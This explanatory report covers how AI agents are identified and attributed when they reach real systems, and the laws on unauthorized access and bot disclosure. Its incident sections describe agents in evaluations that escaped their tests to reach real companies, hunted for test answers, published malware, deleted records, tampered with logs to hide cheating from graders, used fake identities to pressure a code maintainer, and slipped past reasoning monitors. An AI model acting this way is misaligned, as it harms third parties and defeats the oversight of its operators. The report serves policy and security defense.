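Kang and colleagues use "attribution" to mean working out which agent software made a visit. A defender with a complaint needs to know who was running that software, which is much harder to find out.

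Where an agent runs makes a large difference to what a defender gains by recognising it. ChatGPT's agent runs in OpenAI's cloud, so a defender who recognises it can write to OpenAI, which could look for the session in its records. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, so a defender who recognises it learns the name of a program anyone can download and the address of a home or office connection. Some cloud agents are also hard to trace. Fayolle and colleagues saw visits from Skyvern, a commercial agent, arrive through 34 different networks because the service routes its traffic through home connections.

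In September 2026, after researchers published a report on AI agents that were posting on websites, volunteers searched for more of this activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the report's data to his own agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the posting agents used. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, which says it has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and at the time nobody had traced the activity on most of the new sites to a company.

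A site can enforce its own condition of access without finding out who operates an agent, because it only has to decide how to handle each visit. A regulator, however, has to find the operator before imposing a fine. That usually means getting records from the company that hosts the agent, sells access to the model or provides the Internet connection, and some of those companies may be in another country.

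## Incidents in which unmarked AI agents reached real systems

In each of four well-documented cases between September 2025 and July 2026, the public learned whose model was behind an unmarked agent mainly from the organisation that ran the model. No target is known to have worked this out from its own logs.

| Case | From first known activity to attribution | Who supplied it | Had the target noticed anything? |
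|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign | Start not public; the investigation took about ten days | Anthropic, whose model the attackers used | Not public |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 days | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Yes |
| Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic | No, at the two companies it had reached |
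| Fake accounts on GitHub | 3 days | The UK AI Security Institute | Yes, but not that AI was involved |

These cases aren't a representative sample, because they include only attacks that a company or institute found by checking its records and then published.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over about ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts involved, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions.

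Little is public about what the targets saw. Anthropic's report did not include network addresses or similar traces that defenders could search for in their logs, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution to China.

An identification rule would almost certainly have made no difference. The attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing. They could have told their targets the same lie if a rule had required them to state a purpose.

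Anthropic could investigate even though the traffic was unmarked, because the attackers were using its hosted model. If they had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, Anthropic would have had no records to search.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its production systems in mid-July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an autonomous agent system that used many short-lived machines and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company recognized the intruder as an AI agent from its behavior, but did not know which model was involved, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. It had nobody to contact about the agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

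OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after leaving a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They were looking for the test's answers. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

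The technical report gives this sequence for the attribution:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced it to a security test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It also said that one of OpenAI's hostnames and the same storage account appeared in its own evidence.
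- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July instead of 17 July. The difference between OpenAI's own two accounts is more important. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report shows that the team discovered activity in OpenAI's own systems three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and needed information from Hugging Face to connect it to the attack. The first statement may be literally true, but it makes OpenAI sound quicker than it was. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed the date of OpenAI's realisation as unknown.

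The companies' first accounts also differed on how the agents got into Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. The technical report later combined elements of both. Nobody seriously disputes that the agents were OpenAI's. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also attributes the hack to OpenAI's agents.

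An identification rule might have helped. The hostname in Hugging Face's evidence was a kind of accidental mark, though OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found it or understood what it meant. A deliberate mark with a contact address would have been much easier to spot among 17,000 events, and might have saved most of the week between the last recorded action and 20 July.

A mark probably wouldn't have stopped the intrusion. The agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in under 13 hours, on a weekend. Someone at Hugging Face would have had to notice the mark almost immediately, and someone at OpenAI would have had to respond just as quickly. OpenAI also had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port scan inside its research network. Staff identified the source as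 an evaluation of the same type, but advised that they didn't need to stop it.

Learning that the agents were OpenAI's changed how Hugging Face saw the incident. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after OpenAI's announcement that the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record still expected the case to raise questions about liability. Other organisations also depended on OpenAI to tell them about intrusions, because its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners.

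Hugging Face also had trouble proving its identity. When it submitted the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but the test environments, which belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, were connected to the Internet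 by mistake.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The damage differed from case to case:

- Four runs attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. They obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
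- One run published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- One run scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

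The July post was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then broadened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic also states in its later assessment that the model in the first case had deleted records, which the July post did not mention.

Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now says the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this, and that the company should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

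A mark could have helped these targets more than it would have helped Hugging Face, because the targets did not know anything was wrong. A server could automatically refuse any request labelled as a security test that its owner had not approved. Even an unsigned label would be enough, since an outsider would gain little by copying a label that gets requests blocked. If the mark had included a contact address and even one of the 9,000 scanned targets had written to it, Anthropic could have learned of the problem well before its July review.

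The PyPI case is harder because the 15 systems fetched the package themselves, so there was no incoming probe to mark. A rule about probes could have covered only the model's later use of the security company's credentials.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents Internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

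In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The account that had submitted the code argued with him, and a second account joined in, claiming to have reviewed it independently. Demir did not realise he was arguing with AI agents, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

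AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to notify the affected users, then published its account on 4 August. In it, AISI credits "a human maintainer" with catching the code, whereas SC Media mainly credits Demir. In October, AISI (2026) said the incident had caused no real-world harm.

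A mark on the agent's web requests would have reached GitHub, but Demir saw only account names and comments, so GitHub would have had to display the mark next to each account. The most useful part would have been the operator's name, because it would have shown that the supposedly independent reviewer came from the same operator as the code. The label "AI agent" alone would have been less useful, since two agents can belong to different people.

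### Hostile operators and lawful operators whose agents stray

The operator of GTG-1002 intended to break in and would have ignored an identification rule or lied to satisfy it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are lawful operators that publish their addresses and have reputations to protect. They would probably have complied with the rule, but their agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

A target can't easily tell these situations apart during an attack. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face wrote that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". That was a reasonable guess, but the attack turned out to come from an American company's internal test.

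If the operator is lawful, a mark could speed up attribution, but only if the agent can't remove or change it. The operator could, for example, add the mark where traffic leaves its network. Asking the model to identify itself would have been useless on GitHub, where the agent was inventing people. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this behavior severe. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model that disregards harm it has acknowledged can't be relied on to follow a labelling instruction.

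Where an agent's mark is kept matters because some agents try to tamper with records of what they did. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, so not every agent that strays does this, but a mark has to work even for agents that do.

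The agent shouldn't write the statement of purpose either. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, so it might well have labelled its traffic "simulated exercise". Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed this incident because the monitors concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Lawful operators can also fail to mark traffic because they don't know it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their test machines were cut off from the Internet, so neither would have seen a reason to mark anything under a rule that applied only to agents with Internet access. The mark would have to be a default setting on every network where agents run, including outside partners' networks. Either Anthropic or Irregular might have counted as the operator in Anthropic's case, and the contact address would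 need to reach whoever could stop the run.

Even then, some marks would not reach the target system. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through a machine rented by another company's customer and through public web services. The machine and the services make new requests, so a mark added at OpenAI's network might not have gone past them. Tor causes a similar problem, because it encrypts a request before it leaves the operator's network. To preserve its marks, an operator would also have to block such routes.

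Good monitoring by the operator would probably have prevented more harm than a mark. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI ended its incident within an hour of an alert from its general security monitoring, although the agents had been active for up to three days by then. A mark would be most useful when the operator's monitoring fails, as Anthropic's did for months, because the mark lets a target tell the operator what its agents are doing.

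## When unidentified access breaks the law on unauthorized access

In the United States, sending an unmarked probe or hiding that a visitor is an AI agent does not by itself break the main federal law against computer intrusion, which prohibits entering a computer without permission. Permission doesn't depend on whether the visitor gives a name, but concealment can show that the operator knew the visit was unwelcome. British law also depends on permission. Belgium protects uninvited security testers who promptly report what they find, and doesn't require them to label their traffic.

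### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hacking, and it now covers practically any computer connected to the Internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company that sues over an intrusion has to show that the defendant:

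- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
- obtained information as a result;
- obtained it from a "protected" computer, which in practice includes nearly every web server;
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The $5,000 threshold applies to civil suits like this. A prosecutor can bring a misdemeanour charge for the same conduct without proving any loss.

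The Supreme Court describes access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Every server has to process the packets it receives, so courts must decide when sending packets to a server counts as entering it. The Act doesn't define "authorization", and most of the litigation has been about what the word means.

None of these elements mentions the visitor's identity. The Act contains a separate offence of computer fraud, in which deception is central, but that offence also requires unauthorized access.

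Concealment can increase the amount of the loss. Since 2001 the Act has counted the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage as loss. If a defender spends three weeks finding out who sent some traffic, a label would have saved most of that expense. Courts disagree about how much investigation to count, partly because the Supreme Court has said that the definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files.

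### Four decisions on scans, passwords and public pages

The best-known American ruling on port scanning is *Moulton v. VC3*, from 2000. Scott Moulton maintained the emergency-call system of a county in Georgia. While checking its security, he scanned a county web server maintained by another company, VC3. When VC3 asked what he was doing, he stopped and explained who he was, but VC3 still reported him to the police and he was arrested. In the civil case, a federal court rejected VC3's claim under the CFAA because the scan had not damaged the server or made any data unavailable. The court did not rely on the fact that Moulton had identified himself. The ruling offers scanners less protection than it seems to, since it comes from a single trial court and predates the broader definition of loss.

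*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is much more important for agents. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it their passwords. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The law firm Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* that, under the ruling, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and access that continues after such a letter is unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, also said that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorized. So if a site's terms required agents to identify themselves, an agent that didn't would not be breaking the law on unauthorized access for that reason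 alone.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and only his purpose was improper. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. This suggests that an agent doesn't gain unauthorized access merely by stating a false purpose, provided it visits only pages it may open anyway. The Court did not decide whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can.

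*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit found that the CFAA probably doesn't forbid this, because anyone can open those pages without logging in. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

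### When concealment matters

None of these decisions treats a missing label as unauthorized access in itself. Similarly, when the Justice Department revised its charging policy in 2022, it said it would not prosecute people merely for using pseudonyms on a social network that forbids them, or for creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites.

Concealment becomes more serious once an owner has refused a particular operator. If the operator then changes its name or address and returns, a court can infer that it understood the refusal. But an owner can't send a refusal to an operator it can't identify. The court in *Power Ventures* said that getting around an IP block would not by itself be enough to make access unauthorized, because a blocked visitor may not realise that anyone has revoked its permission. An operator that hides completely may therefore never receive the notice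 that would make its access clearly unauthorized. A block page that expressly refuses AI agents might serve as notice, but only if it could be expected to reach somebody at the operator and not just the model.

Forging an identity may count as unauthorized access if the site uses identity to control who gets in. Using a stolen signing key to enter a site that admits only agents with a valid signature closely resembles using a stolen password. Copying a user-agent string is a less clear case, because anyone can send any string, and a site that relies on one hasn't put up much of a barrier.

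### Why Amazon sued Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised these questions about an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Comet sends the same user-agent string as Chrome. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's refusal to send a string showing that a user had switched on the Assistant. Amazon said such a string would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to refuse.

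Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about an earlier product. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had made a deal. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it. *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (PPC Land), citing Amazon's complaint, reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. It also reports that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

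In the October letter, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents as Amazon's conditions of use require, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Even if Perplexity had met the first two demands, Amazon could still have shut it out under the third. Kaba also listed the cost of tracing Comet's activity and building countermeasures as losses under the CFAA, and argued that Perplexity could have prevented them by being open.

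Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and said they endangered users' freedom to choose an assistant.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She followed *Power Ventures*. Customers had allowed the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not, and had said so in writing. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The order never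 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while the court considered Perplexity's appeal.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first time a federal appeals court has considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

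The panel's reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a customer asks for a product, the following happens:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows on the customer's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out and sends the requests to Amazon.

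On the evidence before the panel, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The panel read that word as meaning a person or company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The California law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

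The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on two grounds. First, the earlier court had mostly discussed authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Second, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. It found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak because the claim that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product was rather abstract and the evidence of security risks was limited. The panel thought that blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without good reason.

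The panel decided the case on access, so it didn't rule on whether Perplexity had authorization. It therefore didn't decide whether disguising an agent as Chrome, or updating the software to get past a block, makes access unauthorized. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel didn't consider whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss. Because the ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, the trial court could still reach a different result.

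The panel expressly limited its decision to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon. A developer might itself count as accessing a site if it exercises more control over its agent or if its servers contact the site directly. The panel also left open the possibility of a different result for more autonomous agents. It did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, and it said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

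### What has happened since

In August, Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) says Amazon also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the panel's ruling stayed in place.

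The case then went back to the trial court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that conflicted with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates, because the panel's conclusion rested on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's. Constantin describes Amazon's new approach as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

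Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords, and had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Users who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without a label. It had also recognised Comet, but its block on Comet lasted less than a day.

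### Supporters and critics of the ruling

The digital-rights group EFF, whose brief Mozilla and others joined, says the decision is right both technically and legally. It argues that people who use Comet operate the Assistant just as they operate the rest of the browser. EFF also says that developers who merely build new ways to visit websites often worry about the CFAA, which large companies use to bully them. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues in its brief that a broad reading of the Act could also endanger tools that journalists and researchers use, which work through a volunteer's account.

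Amazon's best counterargument is about vague requests. In a petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon gives the example of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the account pages. The user never decided to visit Amazon, so Amazon says it makes little sense to call the user the one who entered. This objection is serious for agents that choose their own destinations, but much weaker if the customer asks for a product on Amazon, the kind of request the panel described.

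Lawyers outside the case were also divided about what the ruling solves. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as better law than the decision it replaced. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches Internet law, wrote that the panel had left the dividing line for developers "undefined and currently invisible". He cited a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software and helped them avoid blocks. He wondered whether, under the panel's reasoning, Ticketmaster would have had to sue the brokers instead, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

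Goldman also asked how the ruling affects users. The panel invoked lenity partly to protect users from criminal liability, but it also held that they are the ones who access Amazon. They have permission to use their accounts, but if that permission doesn't extend to an unmarked agent, Amazon might try to sue its own customers. Amazon has little commercial reason to do so, but the panel confirmed in a footnote that it can enforce its terms against them.

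The emphasis on where the traffic comes from favors the agents that websites find hardest to identify, which are those that contact the website from the user's own device. Ropes & Gray tell developers that this design is less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA. Developers of cloud agents, which can sign their requests much more safely, now face more legal uncertainty.

### Protection for good-faith security research

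A person who tests a stranger's system for weaknesses usually can't claim to be acting for a customer. Some governments protect such testers if they act in good faith. The United States, Britain and Belgium take very different approaches, but none makes protection conditional on labeling the traffic.

| | Protection for an uninvited tester | Must the traffic carry a label? | Must the tester notify the owner? |
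|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy (2022) | Federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the CFAA | No | Not expressly |
| UK Computer Misuse Act (as it stood at the end of 2025) | None | No, and a label doesn't replace consent | The tester needs consent beforehand |
| Belgium's law on vulnerability reporting | The testing is not an offence if the tester meets the conditions | No | Yes, within 24 hours of finding a weakness |

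The American policy defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from owners doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't require researchers to give advance notice or their names, though a tester who never tells anyone about a serious flaw would struggle to show what the research was for. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still apply their own laws and owners can still sue.

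Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows this. The maximum sentence is two years. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control access, so a tester without permission is in the same position whether they send full contact details with every request or stay anonymous. Good motives aren't a defence, though they may persuade a prosecutor not to pursue the case.

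British security companies have campaigned for years to change this. The CyberUp campaign has proposed a defence under which courts would weigh the likely harm and benefit of the research, its proportionality, and the researcher's intent and competence. Identification isn't one of those factors. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contained no such defence when the government introduced it in November 2025. In December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they observe certain safeguards. The government could make identification one of those safeguards.

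Belgium has had a statutory safe harbour for uninvited testers since 2023, and the current version is in the 2024 law that implements the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. To qualify, a tester must not intend to defraud or cause harm, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the weakness. Within 24 hours of finding it, the tester must send a short notice to the organisation responsible for the system and to the national cybersecurity authority. A full report must follow within 72 hours. The tester can't publish the weakness without the authority's agreement. Testing some sensitive organisations, such as the police and intelligence services, requires their agreement in advance.

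With the Belgian notice, the owner learns about the weakness after the test, when the information is useful, and the tester doesn't have to announce every probe. A label would help the owner sooner, while the requests are arriving. NIS2 also requires member states to let people report vulnerabilities anonymously if they ask, but anyone who later claimed the safe harbour would still have to show that they made the report.

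AI agents make these conditions harder to meet. An operator could miss Belgium's 24-hour deadline if its agent found a flaw on Friday night and nobody read the logs until Monday. The operator would also find it harder to show that testing stayed proportionate if the model had chosen each step. Reliable logs, limits on what the agent can do and an alert when it finds a flaw would help.

### A port scan, an uninvited test and a shopping agent

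Suppose an operator's agent runs a port scan, sending one SYN packet to port 22 on each of a thousand addresses and recording which machines answer. This is very unlikely to violate the CFAA. The agent doesn't enter any of the machines, and *Moulton* supports the view that an ordinary scan causes no relevant damage. That would change if the agent then guessed passwords. The legal position would be less certain if the agent only listed the contents of databases that accept anonymous logins, as some scanning services do.

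In Britain, whether an unidentified scan breaks the law depends largely on intent. A survey of which machines run a login service isn't an attempt to get into them, but a scan to choose targets for a break-in might be the start of an offence. An accurate probing.txt file could help an honest operator explain its intent, but it doesn't grant permission, and its absence doesn't prove a bad purpose.

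Suppose an agent tests a public website for vulnerabilities without permission. It requests a hidden backup file, then puts a quotation mark into an item number to see whether the database fails. *hiQ* offers some support for treating the first request as authorized, because anyone can visit the site without logging in. The second request is riskier because it tests whether a barrier works. If the agent finds a flaw and uses it to extract customer records, a court would very probably find unauthorized access.

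The Justice Department's policy might protect the operator from federal charges if it did no more than confirm the flaw and report it. The owner could still sue over what it spent investigating, if that came to at least $5,000 and the court counted it. The operator would have no special defence in Britain, and in Belgium it would have to report the flaw in time.

Signing the requests would tell the owner whom to call, but it could also increase the operator's legal risk. The owner could use the contact address to order the tester to stop, and continuing after that would be much harder to defend under *Power Ventures*. The signature would also make it easier to prove who ran the test. A researcher who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to leave out the signature, and only a safe harbour that covers civil claims would fully remove that reason.

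The result is less clear if an agent starts a test that nobody intended, as some laboratories' agents did in July 2026. The CFAA requires intentional access, and if the agent is only a tool, a person or company must have intended it. An operator that learned what was happening and let it continue would be in a weaker position than one that didn't know. Failing to mark the traffic might support a claim of negligence, but it wouldn't prove that the operator meant to break in.

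Suppose a customer asks an agent in a browser on their own computer to buy paper towels from a shop where they have an account, and the agent presents itself as Chrome. In the states that the Ninth Circuit covers, the shop would now probably lose a CFAA claim against the developer if the agent works like Comet did on the evidence before the panel. Appeals courts elsewhere can disagree. If the shop's terms require agents to identify themselves, the shop can close the customer's account or sue them for breach of contract. A contract claim against the developer may be harder, unless the developer accepted the terms too.

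Contract law is therefore most useful against agents that log in, because a site can make identification a condition of having an account. Someone who scans a server or tests a public page may never have agreed to any terms, so the site can't easily impose that condition on them. A law such as the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could apply to some of these visitors because it would penalise the concealment itself.

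If the same shopping agent ran in the developer's cloud, the developer's servers would contact the shop directly, and the *Comet* ruling might not protect the developer. The shop could then send a letter refusing access and rely on *Power Ventures* if the visits continued. If the developer then stopped labeling the agent as Chrome and identified it honestly, that wouldn't help much, because the letter would have withdrawn the agent's permission under any name.

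## Laws and bills that require bots to disclose themselves

California and the European Union already require some bots to tell people, but not websites, that they are bots. Two American bills would require disclosure to websites too. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers nearly any software that contacts an online service. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers only visits to news sites. News publishers back both bills because of web scraping, and the bills' wording is poorly suited to port scans and security tests.

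### Older rules against misleading people

California's 2018 bot law makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate with someone in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account. A port scan has no account, and no person reads it. Even the agent that invented a second code reviewer on GitHub in July 2026 would probably fall outside the law, because it didn't mislead a person in order to sell something or influence a vote.

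Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Their providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would probably have to disclose what it is. If the same agent used the restaurant's web form, the disclosure rule probably wouldn't apply, because the agent would be dealing with a server. Article 50 also requires a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. That requirement covers content people may later see and doesn't extend to the requests an agent sends.

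Newer proposals often have the same focus. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) describes a New York bill that would require news media to disclose content substantially created by generative AI. The BOTS Act of 2016, an older federal law, does concern bots that contact machines. It prohibits bypassing the purchase limits that ticket sellers enforce on their websites, but it doesn't require ticket bots to identify themselves.

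### What H.R. 9915 would prohibit

Two Republicans, Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, introduced H.R. 9915 in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text on Lee's website is dated 17 July, before OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that their agents had reached real systems, so the bill can't have been a response to those admissions. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) reports that the last recorded action as of 23 September was the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The prohibitions Brown quotes from the introduced version match the text on Lee's site.

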